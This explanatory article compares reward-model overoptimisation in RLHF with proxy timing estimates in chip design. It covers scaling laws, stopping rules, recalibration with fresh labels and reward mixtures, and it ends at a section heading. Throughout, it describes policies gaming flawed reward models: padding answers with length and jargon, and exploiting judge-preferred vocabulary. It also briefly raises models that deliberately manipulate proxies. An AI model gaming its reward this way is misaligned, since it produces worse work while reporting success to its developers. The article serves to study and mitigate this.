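Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Score and quality then have a correlation of 0.71, and the errors average zero over all answers. But the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error, because an answer is more likely to score highest if its error is positive.

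Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors like these, with both averages set to zero:

expected quality = score × variance(quality) / (variance(quality) + variance(error))

Under this rule, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so well-behaved errors make the gains smaller than predicted but never turn them into losses. A rare, large error can turn a gain into a loss. For example, one answer in 1,000 might contain a trick that earns a score of 8 although its quality is −2.

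| Answers to choose from | Quality of the top scorer, no tricks | Chance that the pool contains a trick | Quality of the top scorer, with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −0.42 |

The trick lowers the correlation over all answers only from 0.71 to 0.68, and a correlation study of 200 answers would have an 82 per cent chance of including no answer that uses the trick. Yet the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is worse, on average, than an answer picked at random.

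A reward model's errors also grow when the optimiser reaches outputs unlike those in the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model can learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then keeps making its answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues connect these effects with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

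### Chip layouts that leave the predictor's range

DREAMPlace is an open-source placer that minimises a smooth version of HPWL while keeping components from crowding together. Chen and Han compared it with other placers on five circuits, measuring timing after detailed routing. DREAMPlace had the lowest HPWL of the existing methods and the worst average WNS, 1.61 times that of the baseline, OpenROAD's built-in macro placer. Its WNS was 2.90 and 2.23 times the baseline on two versions of Ariane, but slightly better than the baseline on two other circuits. The comparison covers only finished layouts, so it doesn't show whether DREAMPlace's timing was better earlier in its run.

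The timing predictor that Chen and Han trained on measurements taken after global routing is a clearer case. Their refinement procedure starts with a finished layout and calculates how predicted timing would change if each component moved slightly. It then moves the components a small step in the direction that improves the prediction, and repeats.

On one processor core, true WNS improved from 0.82 to 0.76 times the baseline over the first 20 steps. It got worse after step 22, which Chen and Han attribute to the layout leaving the range of the predictor's training data. Running past that point did little harm in practice, because the program keeps the layout with the best predicted timing. Runs of 30 and 50 steps ended at 0.76 and 0.77. But this safeguard depends on the same predictor scoring the better layout higher, and the full curve covers only one circuit.

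Chen and Han got a similar result on the same circuit when they added the predictor to DREAMPlace's objective alongside wirelength and density. Raising the weight on predicted timing from 0.001 to 0.01 improved WNS from 0.92 to 0.82 times the baseline, but raising it further to 0.05 worsened it to 0.90. Some of that loss may have come from neglecting wirelength and density.

Even near a finished layout, the predictor is only roughly right about which direction improves the layout. Chen and Han nudged layouts in 100 random directions per circuit and compared the predicted direction of improvement with the true one. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.53 for WNS. A small step in the predicted direction therefore yields about half the improvement of an equally long step in the true direction.

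The predictor is less accurate on unfamiliar layouts even without any optimisation. It was trained on DREAMPlace layouts, and on new DREAMPlace layouts its predictions had an average Spearman's rho of 0.77 with true WNS. On layouts from OpenROAD's placer, rho fell to 0.61. The fall was just as large for the five circuits that appear in both tests. Two circuits from the training set had rhos of 0.68 and 0.55 on the OpenROAD layouts, so training on a circuit did not make up for an unfamiliar style of layout.

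Optimising the learned score still helped overall, with the full method improving final WNS by 22 per cent and TNS by 51 per cent on average over the baseline. Chen and Han ran DREAMPlace for 200 iterations before switching on the predictor, so that the layout would already resemble the training data.

### Quality against distance from the starting policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides early evidence from language models, with human judgement as the final check. It optimised several policies to different degrees against one reward model, then had people compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preferences.

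Tracing such a curve precisely takes a great many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, optimised a policy against each, and tracked the gold score. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

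gain (best-of-N) = √K × (α − β × √K)

gain (reinforcement learning) = √K × (α − β × log √K)

The constants α and β both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues link α mainly to the ordinary errors that selection favours, and β to failures outside the training data. For best-of-N, the gain peaks where √K = α / (2β).

Best-of-N has a convenient limit on how far it can move the policy:

K ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

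For best-of-16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or the 1.84 nats mentioned earlier. The true distance can be smaller, because choosing among 16 answers changes nothing if the policy writes the same answer every time.

With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, and K at its limit, best-of-16 gains 0.90 points. The gain peaks at 1.00 point at 4 nats, or about 148 answers, so the first 16 answers provide 90 per cent of the maximum gain.

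Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains eroded more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

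The reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the verdict and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

### How much optimisation the training data can support

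Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but had no clean formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, developers have M comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. No policy within distance K of the starting one can then gain more than:

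σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. A policy that stays close to the starting one can't favour rare, excellent answers strongly enough to gain much. Moving further helps only if the comparisons contain enough information to identify those answers. Once K exceeds the second term, extra distance can't raise the limit, and may make the policy worse if the reward model is flawed.

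To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. A policy wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, enough to study best-of-N up to about 8 nats. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gain in gold score at any N. With noise-free labels, a curve of the form a + b × √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks. A curve in log M fitted just as well for the smallest reward model, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. A straight line in M explained only 57 per cent of the variation.

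Extra data therefore brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The older formulas treat the reward model as given, whereas the new result implies that a distance limit suited to a small set of comparisons is too strict for a larger one. With ten times as many comparisons, the proven upper and lower bounds suggest raising the limit by roughly 1.2 to 2.3 nats. Nobody can measure p directly, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a limit that already works than for setting the first one.

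Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer would not have. In every experiment, they selected or reweighted stored answers, and they left policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Training, selection and prompting

A developer can't take a safe limit on KL divergence from best-of-N and apply it to reinforcement learning, because the same divergence has different effects under the two methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gain, and also to overshoot. Divergence grew roughly with the logarithm of N in best-of-N and with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

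*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds a third method, rewriting the prompt that accompanies every request to a model. Wahi compares the methods on a toy problem with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
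| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. A formula that can shift probability freely among the outputs represents weight training, and a more restricted formula represents prompting. The starting policy's average quality is 0.31, and the other results follow by direct calculation.

| Method | Proxy A: highest quality on the way | Proxy A: quality at the strongest setting | Proxy B: quality at the strongest setting |
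|---|---|---|---|
| Weight training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-N | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, quality under best-of-N peaks at eight outputs, then declines as output e appears in more of the pools. Prompting does little harm because its formula can't shift enough probability to the rare outputs. That limit doesn't help with proxy B, because the overrated output is already common. Even best-of-2 lowers quality to 0.18. The safest method therefore depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges.

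Distance from the starting policy alone doesn't determine how much a policy exploits the proxy's error either. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs start out equally likely and the proxy overrates the second. A policy 0.28 nats away exploits the error less than the starting policy does because it favours the first output, while a policy only 0.013 nats away exploits it more because it moved towards the second.

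This arithmetic uses invented outputs, and real prompts may not behave like the restricted formula. But Wahi cites one case from a working system, in which a revised prompt used the vocabulary that a language-model judge preferred. The judge passed 80.0 per cent of explanations, up from 23.1 per cent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### When to stop

The usual safeguard in training is the penalty on distance. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Policies at the same distance had the same gold score whatever the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The strength of the penalty also has to be found by trial and error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports trying six values for two of its models, and the values used in its four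 set-ups range from 0.005 to 0.1.

A small logged divergence can be falsely reassuring. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between training steps 15 and 45, while the logged divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

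The log probably gives the divergence as an average per token (a word or piece of a word). At the logged 0.00725 nats, an answer of 300 tokens would then be about 2 nats from the starting policy. If the figure were for whole answers, the early fall in accuracy would be hard to explain, although chance could account for part of it on so few questions. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the change in accuracy from the starting policy to √(K/2), where K is the divergence of whole answers, and that limit would be only 6 percentage points. Developers who set a distance limit need to know whether they are measuring divergence per token or per answer.

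A fixed budget, such as a maximum N, is simple, but someone has to choose its value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes HedgeTune, a method for choosing it with a single round of verdicts. HedgeTune takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, estimates the average true quality at each proxy score, and solves for the N at which best-of-N stops improving. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of answers, a related method that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer gained about 10 per cent in true reward over plain best-of-N once N reached about 50.

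HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but it fails in a simple case. Suppose answers are good if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and bad otherwise. The chosen answer is good 40 per cent of the time at N = 1, 60 per cent at N = 4, 5 per cent at N = 50 and almost always at N = 10,000. A developer should therefore look at the whole estimated curve before trusting a single solution.

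Periodic checks against the verdict don't require that assumption. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules in a simulation where 60 per cent of the reinforcement-learning runs went bad partway through and the rest kept improving.

| Stopping rule | Bad runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At 65 per cent of the planned training | 100% | 64.5% |
| When training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
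| After two declines in a row on an outside test | 99.3% | 1.5% |

Training loss is a poor way to tell good runs from bad ones because it levels off at about the same point in both. The outside test works well if it is frequent and precise. Checking every 5 per cent of training saved 24 per cent of the planned computation, but checking every 30 per cent saved less than 1 per cent. With the noisiest test, the stopping rule missed 30 per cent of bad runs and stopped 14 per cent of good ones.

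The simulation favours this rule because Zhang and colleagues built the bad runs to rise to a single peak and then decline, which is the pattern the rule detects. They say the main missing test is replaying real training runs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence from actual training, where early stopping guided by a statistical detector of reward hacking produced better policies than a distance penalty did, as judged by GPT-4.

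Real runs can show the same rise and fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies with a cheap language-model judge that scored answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they graded the policy on a separate set of prompts with the same judge and with a stronger one that cost about 20 times as much. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 by step 600. When they ignored a random half of the criteria at each step, so that the policy had no fixed target, the score on science questions fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

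A developer who followed the two-decline rule could have recovered most of that loss by going back to the best earlier version. Human verdicts would make the checks much more expensive. Thirty checks of 1,000 medical answers would need 30,000 judgements, or 5,000 hours of doctors' time at ten minutes each. With only 200 accept-or-reject labels per check, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points when doctors accept 30 per cent of answers. Checks of that size would reveal a fall like the one in science but could easily miss the medical one, where the average score over steps 400 to 600 was only 3 points below the peak.

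### What gold reward models leave untested

Gao, Aouad, Khalaf and their colleagues all measured true quality with a gold reward model. This lets researchers score millions of answers, but a gold model is more consistent than people. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, growth with data was still slow. They did not test weaknesses that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone.

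Gold and proxy models can also make the same errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both had the GPT-3 architecture. If both score the same kind of answer too highly, the gold score keeps rising where people would already see a decline, and optimisation looks safer than it is. The gold score could also fall too early, because the gold model is itself a learned proxy and is least reliable on answers far from its training data, which is where the curves turn down. The rise in these curves is therefore better established than the exact position of the peak.

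Yang and colleagues partly defend their stronger judge. A constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the cheap judge's score rose. Because a bias that grows as the policy changes could do this, they looked at which criteria the cheap judge wrongly marked as satisfied, and found shortcuts that resembled templates.

These experiments also provide little evidence about policies that deliberately manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

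A developer could use human ratings to test the most important part of the curve, around the gold model's peak. They could take five versions of a policy from that region and collect 400 accept-or-reject ratings for each, or 2,000 in total. The difference in acceptance rates between any two versions would then have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. That is enough to tell whether people's approval falls sharply where the gold score does, but not to locate a shallow peak exactly.

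## Recalibrating the fast score against the slow one

When a check shows that a proxy has drifted from the verdict, the team can stop optimising or correct the proxy and continue. Chip designers routinely correct their timing estimates, often many times on one layout. Developers of reward models do something similar when they collect new human labels partway through training. The chip methods work largely because signoff software reports a delay for every gate and wire on a path, whereas a person who prefers one answer to another gives no such breakdown.

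### Storing the difference between two timers

After routing, design software swaps thousands of gates for stronger or weaker versions to fix late paths and save power. Running the signoff timer after every swap would take too long, so the software uses its own faster timer. The two timers disagree because the signoff tool's wire calculations are secret and because small errors add up along a path.

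The simplest remedy is offset correction. The software runs the signoff timer now and then and stores the difference at each end point:

offset = signoff slack − fast slack

corrected slack = new fast slack + offset

*Learning-Based Approximation of Interconnect Delay and Slew in Signoff Timing Tools* (Kahng, Kang and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example in which this fails. Two paths, each through two gates, lead to the same output. The signals have 50 picoseconds to arrive, and the example ignores wire delay.

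| Worst path | Slack by the fast timer | Slack by the signoff timer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path, before the change | 50 − (18 + 35) = −3 | 50 − (20 + 40) = −10 | −7 |
| Second path, after the change | 50 − (10 + 35) = 5 | 50 − (18 + 40) = −8 | −13 |

The software stores an offset of −7 and then resizes one gate. This speeds up the first path, so the second is now the worst. The fast timer now gives a slack of 5, and adding the stored offset gives −2. The true slack is −8. The corrected estimate is 6 picoseconds too optimistic because it applies the first path's offset to the second path.

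Kahng and colleagues therefore store offsets for individual parts of the circuit. On the second path, the signoff delay had been 8 picoseconds longer than the fast timer's for one gate and 5 longer for the other. Adding these offsets to the fast delays gives 10 + 8 + 35 + 5 = 58, and a slack of exactly −8. They also changed 5 per cent of the cells in a real test circuit of about 33,000 cells. The largest error at any end point was 105 picoseconds with end-point offsets and 7 with offsets stored inside the circuit.

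These offsets go stale too, because a resized gate has a new delay and changes the load on its neighbours. The software therefore works in a loop:

1. Run the signoff timer and store an offset for every part.
2. Resize gates, using the fast timer plus the offsets.
3. After N cells have changed, go back to step 1.

A larger N saves time but reduces accuracy. The table gives the run time saved on two circuits, compared with running signoff after every 5 per cent of cells, and the average slack error in picoseconds.

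| Cells changed between signoff runs | Time saved, edit_dist | Time saved, matrix_mult | Error, edit_dist | Error, matrix_mult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 2.37 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 15% | 16% | 2.54 | 1.13 |
| 15% | 22% | 21% | 4.43 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 31% | 27% | 6.25 | 1.64 |

Waiting for 30 per cent instead of 5 saves less than a third of the run time and makes the average error 2.6 times as large. The best setting depends on the circuit. Moving from 5 to 10 per cent makes little difference on edit_dist but nearly doubles the error on matrix_mult. The largest errors matter most for worst negative slack, and averages don't show them. With one wire model, raising the setting from 5 to 30 per cent increased the largest error on edit_dist from 15 to 51 picoseconds.

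### Learning the correction

A stored offset is no help with a gate that the signoff timer has never measured. A learned correction can predict the difference from the properties of the gate and its wires. In 2014, Han, Kahng and colleagues, in *A Deep Learning Methodology to Proliferate Golden Signoff Timing*, built a tool called GTX that predicts one timer's results from another's. Its models form a hierarchy:

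- The lowest models correct the delays of gates and wires, and the time for which a storage element needs a steady input before the clock ticks.
- A middle model combines these gate and wire delays into the delay of a stage, which is one gate plus the wire it drives.
- The top model predicts the slack of the whole path from the other timer's slack and from how much the corrected values vary along the path.

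The upper models are meant to reduce the error that would accumulate from adding up the corrected parts. Han and colleagues measured the range of disagreement, meaning the largest difference in path slack minus the smallest. It fell from 139.3 to 21.1 picoseconds between two signoff timers in a 45-nanometre technology, and from 162.8 to 23.1 picoseconds between a signoff timer and a design tool in a 28-nanometre technology.

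Some of the training data came from artificial circuits. Design tools tend to produce gates with moderate loads and signal speeds, so training data from ordinary designs alone would include few extremes. Han and colleagues built chains of gates to cover them.

A new design can still contain gates or wiring unlike anything in the training data. The update rule is to add every case with an error above a threshold, such as 10 picoseconds, to the training set, retrain the models, and test them on the whole new design. Han and colleagues tried this on a design made of five copies of an image-compression circuit, with a tighter clock than the original. The number of outliers fell from 407 to 26, and the update took under three hours. But the test included the cases just added to the training set, so part of the drop may have come from the models fitting cases they had already seen.

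Later work applies learned correction between global and detailed routing. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Timing Consistency*, Chhabria, Jiang and colleagues (2023) first checked whether a straight line could convert wire delays estimated after global routing into final ones. The best slope differed between circuits and between design flows for the same circuit, so a line fitted to one would miscorrect another. They instead trained decision-tree models on features such as wire length, crowding, and how far macros block the route. In one of their examples, the delay estimated after global routing was off by 199 per cent for a wire that had to pass through a narrow gap between two macros.

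They then had the design software repair timing using the predicted values and measured the result after detailed routing. Across 15 layouts of designs with macros, worst slack improved in 13 and stayed the same in two. Prediction added 6 to 29 seconds to runs that took ten minutes to two hours.

In four of the 15 layouts, repairs based on predicted values gave a better worst slack than repairs based on the exact ones. The largest improvement was in one of these four, where repairs using predicted values moved the worst slack from −0.48 to −0.24 nanoseconds and repairs using exact values moved it only to −0.36. Predictions can't be more accurate than the exact values, so some of the gain is probably luck in the later steps. Chhabria and colleagues also had so few designs with macros that they trained partly on other layouts of the circuit they were testing, so the results are better evidence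 of how the predictions perform on new layouts of a familiar circuit than on new circuits.

### Fresh labels for a moving policy

Iterated RLHF is the closest thing in reward modelling to the signoff loop. Developers train a policy, ask people to compare its latest answers, retrain the reward model on their choices, and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters. In place of people, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in each round.

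The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. Fourth-round policies still had positive gold scores at that distance. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested.

Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. This approach had four times as many labels by the last round, which explains part of its lead. But fresh labels also helped on their own. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts did much better than the first one, which was also trained on 1,000 prompts.

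*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of collecting and using the same number of labels. The Google DeepMind team trained a policy with 9 billion parameters, using choices simulated by a larger reward model as labels. One version collected all its labels on the starting policy's answers. A second retrained everything from scratch after every 25,600 labels, and a third made small updates to the reward model and policy after every 64. With equal numbers of labels, the second and third did much better than the first. A fourth version also chose which answers to compare, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched what the first achieved with 200,000.

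Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage would grow to 1,000-fold at a million labels. To get that figure, they extend the curve for the first version to a billion labels, about 5,000 times more than they used. The simulator that supplied the labels also scored the final policies, so the experiment can't reveal faults in the simulator that people would notice.

Training can collapse even with frequent updates. According to the same paper, earlier online methods did so after a number of batches, even though they kept collecting new choices. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

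Developers can also reuse old labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model at intervals and give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write:

weight = (current probability / starting probability of answer A) × (the same ratio for answer B)

If the policy now writes one answer three times as often and the other twice as often, the pair gets six times the weight. On a summarising task and a chatbot task, this weighting produced better policies than standard training, without any new labels.

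But the weights become very uneven as the policy moves. If the logarithm of each ratio follows a normal distribution and the policy is K nats from its start, N labelled pairs are worth only about N × e^(−4K) equally weighted pairs. At 1 nat, 10,000 pairs are worth about 180, and at 2 nats they are worth about three. Flattening the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. Reweighting therefore suits policies that have moved only a short distance, and a policy that has moved as far as those in the four-round experiment needs new labels.

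*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that uses no human labels during training. It updates the reward model using the policy's new answers and the reward model's own scores for them. This may make the scores more consistent, but it adds no information about what people think. A fast timer that never used signoff results would have the same limitation.

### Choosing which answers to label

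Labels on typical answers can miss the errors that an optimiser will find. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) proposes labelling the kinds of answers that optimisation is likely to produce. Developers first train a trial policy against the uncorrected judge. They sample its answers, giving extra weight to the rarer ones, and have experts label the sample. They then correct the judge using these labels and train again from the original policy. The paper calls this envelope sampling because the sample is designed to cover every policy that could result if the judge's errors stay within assumed limits.

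Suppose a policy has one good output and 100 equally likely bad ones that the judge overrates. Together the bad outputs make up 1 per cent of what the policy writes, so each appears on average once in 10,000 samples. A developer who labels ordinary samples needs about 76,000 labels for a 95 per cent chance of seeing every bad output. Under the conditions of a theorem in the paper, about 1,500 envelope samples are enough.

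The theorem assumes that each label corrects only its own output. Real answers almost never repeat word for word, so a judge has to generalise from the labelled answers to similar ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues also say that developers usually can't verify the assumed limits on the judge's errors. Still, in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not. Han and colleagues' artificial circuits also covered extremes that ordinary designs rarely reach.

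Most other methods select answers that the reward model is unsure about. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to their reward model, had the policy write 16 answers to each prompt, and requested a label for the pair the networks disagreed on most. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge during training. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs with nearly equal rewards, on the grounds that these are the most ambiguous.

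The evidence on such methods is mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports strong results with fewer annotations. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a method based on uncertainty and score differences with random choice, using equal budgets, and found random choice hard to beat.

Uncertainty is also a poor guide to the most damaging errors. A trick that the reward model overrates produces a large, confident lead, so a search for near-ties will miss it. People often disagree about near-ties, which makes each label noisier. A sensible set of labels would probably cover uncertain pairs, top-scoring answers from a trial run, and a random sample to measure the reward model's overall accuracy.

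### Calibrating a mixture of rewards

Retraining a reward model changes millions of parameters or more. With only a few hundred labels, a developer may do better to leave the models alone and adjust how much each one counts. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, choose among a policy's possible answers with probability proportional to:

(policy's probability)^α × e^(β × reward score)

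A larger α gives more weight to the policy's preferences, and a larger β gives more weight to the reward model, which has no influence when β is zero. The researchers choose both numbers to maximise the true reward on a calibration set. HedgeTune, the method for choosing N described earlier, is roughly the special case in which α stays at 1 and β can't be negative.

They tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, using 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. The reward model was artificial, so they could set its accuracy. When they kept α at 1 and didn't allow negative weights, the best β fell to zero once the reward model's accuracy dropped to about 40 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. When they allowed negative weights, β went below zero and accuracy on the questions rose again, because a high score was now evidence that an answer was wrong.

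That works when there are at most five options. In free text, most answers that a bad reward model scores low really are bad, so rewarding low scores would be a dangerous way to look for good ones. Setting β to zero is safer there.

Wang and colleagues also used the method with four language models on school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers per problem, and all four supplied scores. The researchers calibrated the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119.

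| Model that writes the answers | One random answer | Equal weights | Best uncalibrated best-of-N | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration helped the three weaker models and made no real difference to the strongest. The test used small models and problems with known answers. Judging 200 answers to each of 200 problems takes 40,000 verdicts. A program can produce these from an answer key, but paying human readers for them would be a major expense. Four answers per problem would need only 800 verdicts, though the weights would be less certain.

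### Corrections that change the ranking

Adding a fixed offset to the fast score, the simplest correction in chip design, does nothing useful for a reward model. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding the same offset to every answer changes neither the best-of-N winner nor the course of training. Multiplying all scores by a positive number also keeps their order, but in training it has the same effect as weakening or strengthening the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

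An offset is useful in timing because the software will repair a path if its estimated slack moves from 5 to −2. Each end point also has its own offset, so the offsets can change which end point looks worst. For a reward model, a correction has to differ between answers to the same prompt to change their ranking. If one answer scores 3.0 with 400 words and another scores 2.6 with 150, subtracting a point from both leaves the longer answer ahead. But if labels show that the reward model gives 0.2 points too many per 100 words, the corrected scores are 2.2 and 2.3, and the shorter answer ranks higher.

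Length is an easy case because anyone can count words. Timing engineers can list every part of a path and add up the delays to get the path's total delay, but nobody has such a list for the quality of an answer. Grouping a reward model's errors by type gives a partial breakdown. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs that each contained a good answer and one designed to exploit the reward model. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 68 to 84 per cent, but every model had at least one weak category. In a category called hedge stripping, one model preferred the good answer only 21 per cent of the time.

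A developer can correct errors of a known type, much as Kahng and colleagues corrected individual gates. But researchers know only the types they thought to test for, and a policy may find others. Types can also overlap, so correcting separately for length and confident tone might count the same error twice.

Rubrics offer a better substitute. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one, so people can check each mark separately. Subtracting a fixed amount for each criterion would again leave the order unchanged. What helps is to measure how much each mark can be trusted. Here is an example with invented numbers:

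| Criterion | People agree it is met when the judge says yes | People say it is met when the judge says no | Value of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is correct | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| The risks are clear | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |

According to the judge, one answer meets only the first criterion and another meets only the second, so each scores one point. After correction, the first answer is expected to meet 0.95 + 0.40 = 1.35 criteria and the second 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. A few hundred labels would be enough to estimate such rates. Developers can also use the labels to rewrite a criterion that the judge misreads, as Dandapanthula and colleagues did in several of their experiments.

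The correction is only partial. A policy can meet every criterion on the list while neglecting qualities that nobody wrote down. The rates also change as the policy learns which phrases get a yes, so they become outdated, just as stored timing offsets do.

### When to recalibrate

In chip design, the simplest trigger for recalibrating is the number of cells changed since the last signoff run. Counting every change is better than comparing the current layout with the last calibrated one, because a comparison misses changes that were later reversed. Kahng and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the cells in a circuit and then changed them back. When the fast timer ignored small changes in delay to save computation, its slack estimates did not return to their original values, even though the circuit had.

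A learned correction needs an update when a design uses new types of gate, when errors exceed a threshold such as 10 picoseconds, or when either tool changes. Han and colleagues report that the disagreement between tools changes with each release, and mature tools typically have two releases a year.

For a reward model, the equivalent of changed cells is the policy's distance from the version whose answers people last labelled. No study gives a threshold that works everywhere, so a developer should set one from the reward model's measured accuracy. At regular intervals, people could compare 200 random pairs of the current policy's answers. If the reward model's agreement with their choices fell from 75 to 65 per cent between two checks, the drop would be about 2.2 times its standard error, which is reasonable grounds for collecting more labels. A new type of prompt, a new policy or a change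 in the instructions to raters should also trigger a check, whatever the distance.

The 10-picosecond rule doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because a signoff timer gives the same result every time and human raters don't. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 90 per cent of pairs, and raters independently pick the worse one in 20 per cent. The model and the raters disagree on 26 per cent of pairs, and the rater is wrong in 18 of every 26 disagreements. Retraining on the disagreements alone would mostly teach the reward model the raters' mistakes. A developer using this rule should first ask several more people about each disputed pair.

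The policy may also need to start over after a recalibration. A chip program can keep working on the same layout, because it can reverse a bad gate swap once the signoff timer has flagged it. Wolf and colleagues found policies much harder to repair. When they started each round from the previous round's policy, runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover, even with a newer reward model. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice, although it discards the training from earlier rounds.

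## Safety margins and pass/fail limits

Recalibration shrinks a proxy's errors but doesn't remove them, so chip designers also try to make the remaining errors fall on the safe side. Estimating that a signal arrives later than it does wastes some power and area, but estimating that it arrives earlier can hide a fault until signoff. Designers therefore use timing methods that can only err towards lateness, add margins for conditions they haven't analysed, and require the finished layout to meet each limit separately. Developers of reward models have tried versions of all these practices, but so far without the timing methods' guarantee that any errors will be on the safe side.

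### Worst cases where paths merge

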